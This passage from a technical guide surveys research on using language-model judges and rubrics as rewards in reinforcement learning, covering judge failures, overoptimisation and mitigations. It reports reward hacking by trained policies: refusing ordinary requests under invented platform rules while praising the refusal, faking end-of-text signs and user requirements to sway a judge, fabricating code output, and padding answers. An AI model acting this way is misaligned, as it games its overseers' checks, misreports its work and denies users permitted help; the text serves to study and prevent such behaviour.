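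Judging can also fail because the prompt exceeds the judge's context length or because the judge refuses to grade a topic such as criminal law, as in LongJudgeBench. NVIDIA warns that calls can time out when the judge has too many requests, and that a reasoning judge's reasoning can end up in the text that the software searches for a verdict. In NVIDIA's example, the software accepts whichever label appears first. If the judge's reasoning mentions "complied" before its final verdict of "refused", the software could record the wrong verdict without reporting an error.

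The software has to assign some reward when no verdict arrives. NVIDIA's example gives a failed call 0.5, the same as an unreadable verdict. GRPO compares each reward with the rest of the group, so this default favours an answer with a failed call if the policy handles the question badly and penalises it if the policy handles the question well. Suppose seven of eight answers are refusals that score 0, and the call to the judge fails on the eighth. The eighth then has the highest score in the group and an advantage of 2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. If the other seven had all scored 1, its advantage would be −2.65.

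Random failures of this kind only add noise, but failures that depend on the answer bias what the policy learns. If the longest answers exceed the judge's context length, a default score of 0 teaches the policy to write less, however good those answers are. A default of 0.5 teaches it to write more on hard questions, where an ungraded answer scores higher than a bad one. Refusals to grade can have a similar effect. If a judge refuses to grade any answer to a question about a murder trial, the scores are all equal and the group provides no training signal. If it refuses to grade only the answers that describe the evidence in detail, a default of 0 favours vague answers.

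A penalty makes sense when the policy caused the failure, as when Chen and colleagues gave −1 to answers in the wrong format. When the judge caused it, a safer approach is to retry the call and, if it fails again, leave that answer out and calculate the group's average from the rest. This avoids a false reward or penalty, but if the judge keeps failing on the same kind of answer, the policy gets no training signal from those answers. Developers need to track failures by answer length and topic, because the failure rate can be low overall but high among the longest answers.

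## Does a more accurate judge train a better model?

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of labelled answers, which developers often use to choose a judge, is a weak guide to how well it works as a reward. Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, trained two judges whose agreement with a much larger model was 87.8 and 85.9 out of 100. The larger model gave low final scores to the policies trained with the more accurate judge and very high scores to those trained with the less accurate one. However, at least one of the high-scoring policies had learned to fool both its training judge and the larger model.

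### What a fixed test leaves out

A test set contains answers written before training began, so it can miss errors that the policy later learns to exploit.

Suppose two judges mark the same 1,000 answers about a town's old bridge as acceptable or not. Judge A wrongly accepts five answers that cite a town archive that doesn't exist and makes no other mistakes, so its accuracy is 99.5%. Judge B makes random mistakes on 100 answers, so its accuracy is 90%. But in a training step with 512 answers, two or three will cite the nonexistent archive, and Judge A will reward them. If training leads half of the answers to cite it, Judge A's accuracy falls to 50%, while Judge B's stays at 90%.

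Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect with a design that later studies copied. One fixed reward model stood in for human opinion and labelled the data for training other reward models, which then supplied the reward. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the fixed model's scores for it rose at first and then fell, even though training kept raising the reward. This decline is called *overoptimisation*.

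More data postpones the decline, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the real improvement that a reward model can support:

largest gain ≈ constant × √(the smaller of K and log M)

*M* is the number of labelled comparisons used to train the reward model. *K* is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from the starting model's. Once K exceeds log M, pushing the reward higher brings no real gain and may do harm. If the formula held exactly, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the limit by only about 40%.

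Aouad and colleagues tested the formula by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard and having smaller ones pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each prompt. The predicted dependence on M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best scores. The prediction still fitted well when random noise reversed a third of the labels. But all the answers came from the unchanged starting model, so the experiment couldn't show whether a policy would learn new tricks during training.

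### Random errors and repeated errors

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately added errors to a perfect checker to see which ones do lasting damage. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers. Both models answered about 20% of problems correctly before training and about 90% after training with the perfect checker.

| Planted error | Result of training |
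|---|---|
| Rejects half of the right answers at random | Slower, but similar final accuracy |
| Accepts a fifth of the wrong answers at random | Slower, but similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | Slower, but similar final accuracy |
| Accepts wrong answers that are numerically close | Improvement stops early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Improvement stops early |
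| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy collapses to almost zero |

When the checker made random errors, correct answers still received higher rewards on average. Wrongly rejecting answers in a particular format also did little lasting harm, because the models could switch to another format. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo got past the language detector by repeating words.

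Wrongly accepting answers was worse, because the models could then earn the reward without getting the sum right. When "Certainly" earned the reward, they mostly kept their reasoning and added the word at the start. When "python" earned it, they wrote something that looked like code and made up its output, so training reinforced a habit that produced wrong answers.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference using *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to answers with a certain feature. Suppose a group has two right and two wrong answers, and a perfect checker gives the right ones an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1. If a phrase appears in both of the right answers and one of the wrong ones, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.33. Rewarding a common phrase tended to stop improvement early if the phrase's conditional advantage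 was positive, and led to collapse if it was negative. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage usually disappeared before they could do much harm.

The checker's error rate at the start of training didn't predict how good the trained model would be. One version of the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one. A one-sided version accepted only those that were too high, or only those that were too low. The one-sided version accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but it trained worse models, probably because it pushed them to overestimate every sum or underestimate every sum.

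Using the perfect checker in one step out of ten largely fixed the cases where improvement had stopped early. Preventing a collapse required using it in every second step. A developer could similarly alternate between a judge that needs little compute and a stronger one, although no judge of long reports is perfect.

The experiments used simple sums and planted errors, but Gupta and Joshi found a similar pattern in their survey. Errors that a policy can exploit cause plateaus or collapse, while random errors mostly slow learning. They add that random errors can also lower the final result when the amount of training is fixed and a penalty limits how far the policy can move.

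Real judges seem to repeat their errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with classifier-like models that return only probabilities. On criteria with graded levels, the two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with human labels. Sending a classifier's uncertain verdicts to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, because both tended to be wrong on the same items. Combining judges therefore cancels less error than it would if their mistakes were independent.

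### Two judges with similar accuracy

Liu and colleagues followed the design of the 2022 overoptimisation study, with language models as judges. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b served as the *gold judge*, whose scores count as correct by definition. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict its scores. Some gave a score immediately. Others first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and then trained with GRPO on this reward:

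reward = 1 − (judge's score − gold judge's score)² ÷ 81

A judge that is two points off gets 0.95, and one that is nine points off gets 0. A reply without a valid score gets −1.

The measure of accuracy was *Krippendorff's alpha*, which corrects for chance agreement and here penalizes large gaps between two scores more than small ones. The figures below are alpha times 100, so 100 is perfect agreement. They come from 738 answers of the same kind as the judges' training data. Each judge then supplied the reward for training one or more small policies, such as Llama-3.1-8B, and the gold judge graded the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

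| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric | 89.7 | Similar reward hacking |
| 4B, long reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a very high level |
| 8B, long reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a very high level |
| 8B, medium reasoning | 86.0 | Lower on average than with long reasoning |
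| 8B, short reasoning | 79.9 | More severe reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning without imitating the gold judge | 85.1 | Similar reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning without imitating the gold judge | 86.0 | Similar reward hacking |

By the end, the training judges gave almost all of these policies high scores, so the reward alone would have made almost every run look successful. The 14B judge with a rubric had the highest agreement in the table, and the gold judge had written the rubrics, but training with this judge still produced policies that the gold judge scored badly.

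Larger judges without reasoning delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak, but none of the four sizes prevented the decline. Long reasoning alone wasn't enough either. Policies trained with the smallest reasoning judge (1.7 billion parameters) still peaked and then declined, though less severely than those trained with its non-reasoning counterpart. An ordinary Qwen3-4B that reasoned but hadn't been trained as a judge brought very little improvement.

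A common safeguard is a *KL penalty*, which reduces the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths from 0.001 to 0.1 with the 14B judge and saw similar reward hacking with all of them. Stopping training at the peak would have kept some of the early gain, but a developer can find the peak only with a grader that the policy hasn't learned to exploit.

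### How one policy earned its high scores

Liu and colleagues found a problem with the seemingly successful policies trained with long-reasoning judges when they read the answers. In all 100 answers they inspected from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B judge, the model used the same strategy. It refused the request, claimed that a platform policy prohibited it, and made up a rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for. It also marked the answer as finished and added an assessment praising its own refusal. One of the refused requests was for a short essay on habits that lead to success.

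The gold judge treated the invented rule as real and gave the refusal a high score, even though its prompt already included a warning about answers crafted to earn high scores. Several further changes to the prompt, some aimed at this trick, didn't solve the problem.

The strategy also worked on a third judge, GPT-4.1, which compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model on the widely used benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. GPT-4.1 chose the policy's creative writing over Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. This placed the policy, which has 8 billion parameters, above DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5, and just below OpenAI's o3. On the benchmark's harder technical questions, the policy scored only 39%.

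Training with a pairwise judge produced a policy that did even better, with 91% on creative writing and 86% on the technical questions. The policy added false signs that the text had ended, repeated praise of its own answer, and extra requirements that its answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as if they came from the user and marked down the other answer for not meeting them.

The most likely explanation is that judges trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning also acquired its weaknesses, so a policy that exploited those weaknesses would score highly with both. The judges trained without this reasoning probably had more weaknesses that the gold judge didn't share, so policies that exploited them would still get low gold scores. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits the results for the two 4B reasoning judges. Their agreement was almost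 the same (85.9 and 85.1), but only the judge trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning produced policies with high gold scores.

The gold judge was therefore a poor held-out judge for these runs. It didn't supply the reward itself, but it had labelled all the data for the model that did. GPT-4.1 had no such role and still failed, so a judge can fail even when it is independent of the reward.

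The study has two main limits for anyone training on long reports. First, prompts and answers could each have at most 2,048 tokens, or about 1,300 words. Longer answers would give a policy more room to hide an instruction to the judge or praise for itself, but also give the judge more real content to assess. Second, the study used a model as the standard of quality, so it didn't measure how often people would have preferred the policies at earlier stages of training. A simple check for refusals would have exposed the first policy, though probably not the pairwise one.

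### Telling apart answers to the same question

Accuracy figures often pool many prompts, which can hide how poorly a judge ranks the answers within a GRPO group. Suppose experts give two answers to an easy question 9 and 7, and two answers to a hard one 5 and 3. A judge gives the same answers 8, 8, 4 and 4. Its scores have a correlation of 0.89 with the experts', but it ties the two answers in each group, so its scores provide no training signal.

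*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found a milder version of this problem when GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100. The test had 5,000 prompts with four answers each. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and it gave two answers to the same prompt equal scores about two thirds of the time.

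Landesberg measured the practical effect by having the judge pick the best answer to each prompt:

recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice) ÷ (quality of the best answer − quality of a random choice)

The judge achieved 21% of the possible improvement over choosing at random. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, comparing the answers directly raised this share from 21% to 61%. That test included some very easy pairs, and the advantage was less consistent with four answers. Landesberg didn't train any policies, so the link to GRPO is an inference from how the method works.

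Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained policies with GRPO on medical and scientific questions with rubrics. The judges were Qwen2.5-3B and the stronger gpt-oss-20b. For each judge, they tried different ways of asking for verdicts. gpt-oss-120b graded the trained policies, and a majority vote of three larger models provided the labels for measuring the judges' accuracy.

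| Change | Judge's accuracy | Trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of 0–10 per criterion instead of true or false (gpt-oss-20b) | Lower in all 4 settings | Better in 7 of 8 comparisons |
| Verdict first, then the explanation (both judges) | Best of three formats in 5 of 8 settings | Best of three formats in 12 of 16 comparisons |
| All criteria in one call (both judges) | Lower in 7 of 8 settings | Better in only 6 of 16 comparisons |

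In the first row, a less accurate judge trained slightly better policies, probably because scores from 0 to 10 produced fewer ties. In the other two rows, higher accuracy mostly went with better training results.

The improvements from finer scores were small, at most 0.032 on a scale of 0 to 1, and the others were below 0.02. The final grader also belongs to the same model family as the stronger judge and was one of the three models that supplied the labels. These results are a reason to check how often a judge gives ties, but they don't show that accuracy is unimportant.

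Giving the verdict before the explanation helped most with the weaker judge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate explanation can lead a weak judge to the wrong verdict. Liu and colleagues found that reasoning before the verdict was valuable, but they had trained their judges to do it well.

### Right verdicts for the right reasons

A judge may choose the better answer because of a feature that a policy can easily copy. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user is upset about a presentation that went badly. The judge correctly prefers the more sympathetic reply, but gives the reply's bullet points as the reason. Training with this judge would encourage bullet points whether or not the reply was sympathetic.

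Lai and colleagues compared two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. They used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy, and both policies' rewards rose steadily. On other tests, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

To find out why, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each correct verdict and checked whether the judges' explanations identified the same decisive difference. RRM-32B gave the wrong reason for 37% to 62% of its correct verdicts, depending on the benchmark, and Qwen3-14B for 20% to 40%. They then calculated a *fidelity score*, the share of all items on which a judge gives both the right verdict and a sound reason. Across the judges they used for training, this score correlated with the trained policies' average results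 at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with only 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy.

This contrast depends heavily on one judge, RRM-32B. The published figures are consistent with a comparison of only seven judges. Recalculating from the other six gives a correlation of 0.81 to 0.92 for the fidelity score and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. The fidelity score still predicts training results better, but by a much smaller margin, and six judges are too few to be sure of the difference.

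Training a judge only to give the right verdict can make its reasons worse. On one benchmark, this training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with the wrong reason rose from 40% to 47%. Lai and colleagues instead rewarded the judge only when both the verdict and the reason were right. Accuracy reached 76.3%, and the share of correct verdicts with the wrong reason fell to 29%. DeepSeekMath-V2 similarly uses a meta-verifier to check the faults that a verifier lists.

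The policy trained with this judge averaged 61.7 on eight tests, compared with 59.4 for the policy whose judge was trained on verdicts alone and 53.9 before training. Nearly all of the gain came from tests of general conversation, including Arena-Hard-V2, where the score rose from 26.5 to 60.2. Scores in mathematics, science and coding fell slightly. The policies that Liu and colleagues trained also scored highly on Arena-Hard-V2, so people need to read the answers to confirm a gain there.

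### Tests that resemble the training task

A benchmark predicts training results better when its questions match the purpose of the training. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used GRPO to train the same starting model with 17 reward models. The reward models' accuracy on M-RewardBench, a general multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in the trained models' results. Their accuracy on a benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60% in tests where that knowledge mattered. For long reports, the closest equivalent would be a benchmark of reports written by the model being trained, with several reports for each prompt and labels from experts.

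*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that ordinary accuracy on such a test counts every wrong ranking equally, although some do no harm to training and a few help. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, giving more weight to the harmful mistakes usually predicted the trained model's performance better, but the prediction was still weak in some cases.

A judge's resistance to reward hacking may matter more than either kind of accuracy. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers. Answer lengths were much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model, and the policy did better on Arena-Hard, even after a correction for style. Higher scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, did not reliably lead to better policies.

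Gupta and Joshi describe similar cases from other studies. One verifier was far more accurate than its alternative but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. In another study, a judge that used checklists was less accurate than specialised reward models but trained better policies. In a third case, a policy learned during training to exploit a reward model that had withstood deliberate attacks in tests.

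## Can answers get worse while their rubric scores rise?

Training can make a model's answers worse even when the judge applies every criterion in the rubric correctly, because the rubric may leave out something important. In a medical training run at the data company Scale AI, a panel of three strong judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it graded with rubrics. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

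### How a rubric becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write rubrics for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, using reference answers as a guide. Each criterion is essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9). In the simplest version, the reward depends on which criteria the judge marks as met:

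reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all the criteria

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. Three of the criteria are:

- The answer applies the formula correctly (essential, 1.0).
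- It recommends about 150 units in the first four hours (essential, 1.0).
- It explains why the first dose is only a partial correction (important, 0.7).

An answer that applies the formula and recommends 150 units without explaining why scores 2 ÷ 2.7 ≈ 0.74. One that recommends all 780 units scores 1 ÷ 2.7 ≈ 0.37. An answer that meets all three criteria scores 1, even if it says that bicarbonate makes blood more acidic, because no criterion covers that mistake.

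In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10. This worked best overall. On HealthBench, a small Qwen model trained this way had a relative gain of up to 31% over one whose judge gave a score from 1 to 10 without a rubric. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the relative gain was up to 7%.

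Reference answers account for part of the benefit. In a separate experiment on HealthBench prompts, a model trained with an overall score from the judge reached 23.9%, and showing the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%. Training with rubrics written without references did about as well (32.0%), and rubrics written with them did better (35.9%).

GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards and also graded the main HealthBench results, so a policy that had learned to exploit it would have scored well on both. The multiple-choice gain is smaller but harder to attribute to such exploitation.

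### When the judge credits criteria that an answer doesn't meet

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separated errors by the judge from gaps in the rubric. Other judges graded the same answers with the same rubrics to find the judge's errors, and compared answers with and without the rubric to find its gaps.

One study used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions. In each field, it ran the training once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (gpt-oss-120b). The held-out judges were a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

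Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit and calculated an *exploitation rate*:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. Criteria the judge already credited don't count, so the rate describes what the policy has recently learned.

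| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b (strong) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The policy trained with the weak judge improved at first. In medicine, the panel's score for it rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. Its HealthBench score, graded by GPT-4.1, rose from 0.21 to 0.29 and then fell to 0.28. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.32 on HealthBench and stayed there. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise in exploitation under the weak judge.

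Part of the rise in the exploitation rate may come from how it is calculated. A judge sometimes changes its verdict by chance, and once real improvement stops, credits given by chance make up a larger share of new credits. But chance alone wouldn't keep raising the training judge's total score while the panel's score levelled off.

The panel also makes mistakes. In a separate test against medical experts' verdicts, its unanimous rejections had a macro-F1 of 80.5 out of 100, compared with 80.2 for the strong training judge and 76.3 for the weak one. Experts would therefore probably agree with the strong judge in some cases where it disagrees with the panel, so the strong judge's true exploitation rate could be lower than the measured 15% to 21%.

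### Three kinds of mistaken credit

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to describe 53,447 mistaken credits and sort them into three types. The examples below are invented and concern the history of the old town bridge.

| Judge's mistake | Share | Criterion | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36% | Gives the year the bridge closed and the reason | Only the year |
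| Treats something implied as if it were stated | 35% | Explains why the council rejected repairs | The council rejected repairs, and one councillor owned the ferry |
| Accepts something on the same topic | 29% | States that the council rejected repairs seven times | The council often argued about repairs |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the share of each type was almost the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. The prompt for both judges already included an instruction to reject a criterion if any part of it was unmet, so splitting compound criteria would probably help more than repeating that instruction.

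### When the rubric leaves out what matters

The preference reversal described at the start of this section comes from the medical run with the strong judge. The panel also rated the answers to 500 prompts on a seven-point scale without seeing the rubrics.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
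| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

All three panel members rated the trained model higher on completeness and lower on correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. Training with the strong judge reduced the loss of quality but did not prevent it. In a comparison of all four runs, overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with the weak judge, and by 0.95 in medicine and 0.31 in science with the strong one.

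However, the instructions for grading without a rubric favored accuracy over coverage. The panel was told to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer, and to base the correctness score on the number of errors, with five or more earning the lowest mark. A longer answer can therefore lose points for correctness even if the same share of its claims is true as in a shorter one. Nobody checked whether patients or doctors would also prefer the original answers, and some readers might accept more errors in return for fuller coverage.

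The decline was much smaller on HealthBench questions, where the same trained model lost 0.24 points in overall quality. The panel preferred the original on about 57% of the HealthBench prompts with a clear winner under both kinds of grading. HealthBench rubrics give more weight to avoiding errors, but Mahmoud and colleagues used them only to test the finished models, so the smaller decline doesn't show that training on more balanced rubrics would work better.

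HealthBench scores also rose in this run, although the panel preferred the original answers when it graded without rubrics. A rubric-based benchmark can miss the same problems as a rubric-based reward.

### Why long answers profit

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 rubric criteria by what the judge must check. About 90% of the weight rewards including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% depends on avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is easier for rubric writers to list the facts an answer should contain than every way it could mislead or go off topic.

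Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria, each worth 0.05 of the reward. Nineteen each require a particular fact, and one requires that the answer contain no false statements. If an extra paragraph has a 25% chance of supplying another required fact and a 25% chance of introducing the answer's first error, the expected gain and loss are both 0.0125, so adding it doesn't change the expected reward. But an answer can fail the criterion about false statements only once. After the first error, further errors don't lower the reward, so any paragraph that might supply another required fact raises the expected reward.

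In the medical run, answers met only 36% of the criteria for verified correctness, by weight, before training. Many answers had therefore already lost that part of the reward, so adding errors could not reduce it further.

During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters (roughly 350 to 950 words). The share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for those that require certain content, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for those that require avoiding errors and unwanted content. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which rose from 26% to 60%. A policy can add these to almost any medical answer without more knowledge of the question.

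Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different points in training, so that differences in question difficulty would not affect the results. Answers that met more of the criteria for presence were longer (a correlation of 0.53) and contained more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false hardly varied with the number of these criteria met (−0.01). This suggests that the longer answers contained more errors mainly because they made more claims. LongReward's training also added unsupported facts, even as the share of supported facts rose.

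This explanation rests on correlations, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train on rubrics with a different balance and compare the results. They also ran each setting only once, so they couldn't measure how much results vary by chance between training runs. The policy could write at most 2,000 tokens per answer, so the experiment doesn't show how far the decline would go for a policy that writes 6,000-word reports and has much more room to add material.

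### A warning signal without an outside judge

Grading every checkpoint with three strong judges is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs only the policy and the rubrics, called the *self-internalization gap*. At each checkpoint, the policy reads the rubric and writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts. The software then calculates how probable the policy finds each answer with and without the rubric in its prompt:

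gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

Suppose the averages are −1.0 without the rubric and −0.6 with it. The gap is −0.4, so removing the rubric makes each token about two thirds as likely on average. If later training narrows the gap to −0.1, each token is about 90% as likely without the rubric as with it. The policy has become much more likely to write such answers without the rubric.

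This is a useful target because the policy follows the rubric well when the rubric is in its prompt. Before training, the panel gave the model 0.75 on medical questions with the rubric in the prompt. Without the rubric, the model never scored above 0.38 during training with the weak judge.

Within each of the four runs, the gap and the panel's score correlated at 0.91 to 0.97. The gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run. In three medical runs with the weak judge, stopping when the gap was closest to zero left the panel's score at most 0.13 points below its highest value, on a scale of 100. Stopping at the training judge's peak left it 0.45 to 1.81 points below. The gap was therefore an accurate signal of when to stop, though the loss it prevented was fairly small by this measure.

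The gap can show that a policy has stopped learning to follow its rubric, but not that the rubric is incomplete. With the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of the medical run, even though the panel preferred the original model when grading without rubrics.

### Hiding part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) aims to prevent a policy from relying on a few easy criteria. At each training step, it removes a random 30% to 50% of a prompt's criteria from the reward, always leaving at least three. It scores all answers in a GRPO group on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

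Suppose two answers each lead a rival by four points. One leads on a single criterion worth four points, and the other on four criteria worth one point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average two points. But the first answer's lead is either four or zero, while the second's is between one and three about 88% of the time. The reward therefore varies more for an answer that relies on one trick than for one that is better in several ways. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation of their results.

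GPT-4o-mini judged the Qwen3 policies' answers during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged their answers to new medical and scientific questions in testing. The late scores below are averages over training steps 400 to 600.

| Policy and field | Peak without dropout | Late score without dropout | Late score, 30% dropped | Late score, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
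| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. On the science questions, the 8B policy fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Stopping at the peak without dropout would have given a much better score (67.5) than continuing with dropout (57.4), but finding the peak requires a good held-out judge. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none.

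The medical gains could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues ran one medical setting twice, training the 4B policy with half the criteria dropped, and got late scores of 26.2 and 23.1. The score without dropout was 23.2, so the second run showed no gain. The 8B policy's gains of six to seven points in science are more convincing, although they ran each of those settings only once.

Many rubrics also contain near-duplicate criteria. If two criteria test the same thing and each is dropped independently half the time, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together raises this to 50%. In the main comparison, this *block dropout* improved late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain came from the setting that was run twice, and in its other pair of runs ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

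### Attacking the rubric before training

Dropout never adds a missing criterion. RubricArmor, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rubric Armor*, searches for missing or vague criteria before training starts:

1. An attacking model writes an answer that is meant to satisfy the whole rubric but contains a serious defect.
2. One judge confirms that the answer gets full marks, and another that the defect is real and makes the answer substantially worse.
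3. A repair model revises the rubric, and the judge checks that the bad answer now loses marks.
4. A reviewing model checks that the revision keeps the other valid criteria, and the process repeats for up to seven rounds.

In one example, the rubric requires an answer to name Paris as the capital of France. An answer that does so but places Paris in Asia gets full marks, so the repair adds a check on the location. Each criterion must also test only one thing, which should reduce mistaken credit for compound criteria.

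On nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better, a judge using RubricArmor's rubrics chose correctly 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Having the attacker write an actual bad answer seems to matter, since accuracy fell to 71.7% when it only described possible defects. The number of criteria stayed nearly constant, so the gain came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

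The researchers then used rubrics for 2,000 chat prompts to train three small policies. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, but its lead was sometimes tiny. On AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, Qwen3-4B scored 42.4% with RubricArmor and 42.2% with the next best method. For Qwen2.5-3B, the scores were 24.3% and 22.8%.

RubricArmor had the highest score in every comparison that corrected for length or style, so longer answers probably don't explain its lead. The researchers call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking. Tracking a held-out judge's scores throughout training, as the dropout study did, would provide stronger evidence. The method also depends on a judge detecting each defect, so a false claim that the judge fails to detect would never lead to a repair.

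### Adding criteria during training

Some problems appear only after the policy has changed, so *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds criteria at every training step. For each prompt, the method pairs eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. OpenAI's o3-mini then turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria. About eight new criteria per prompt remain after duplicates are merged.

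In their example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the only criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and another adds an unnecessary detail about solubility in acid. Both get full marks. Comparing the two answers could produce one criterion that rewards the useful addition and another that discourages the irrelevant one.

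Rezaei and colleagues also prove a limit on how far an incomplete rubric can push training in the wrong direction. The limit shrinks as the total weight of the missing criteria falls, which supports adding important criteria. However, the proof assumes that the judge grades every criterion correctly, and new criteria don't help if the judge credits answers that fail to meet them.

The method improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics, on general benchmarks and on prompts kept out of training, but this doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reducing reward hacking. The method also needs eight extra comparisons for every prompt at every training step, so preparing rubrics in advance requires less computation during training.

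*DR Tulu* (2025) applies evolving rubrics to a model that searches the web and writes research answers. The model's instructions require it to support every non-trivial claim with retrieved evidence and to tag the exact words that the evidence supports. These tags would let a judge compare each claim with its source instead of relying on an overall impression of the report.

### Do negative criteria help?

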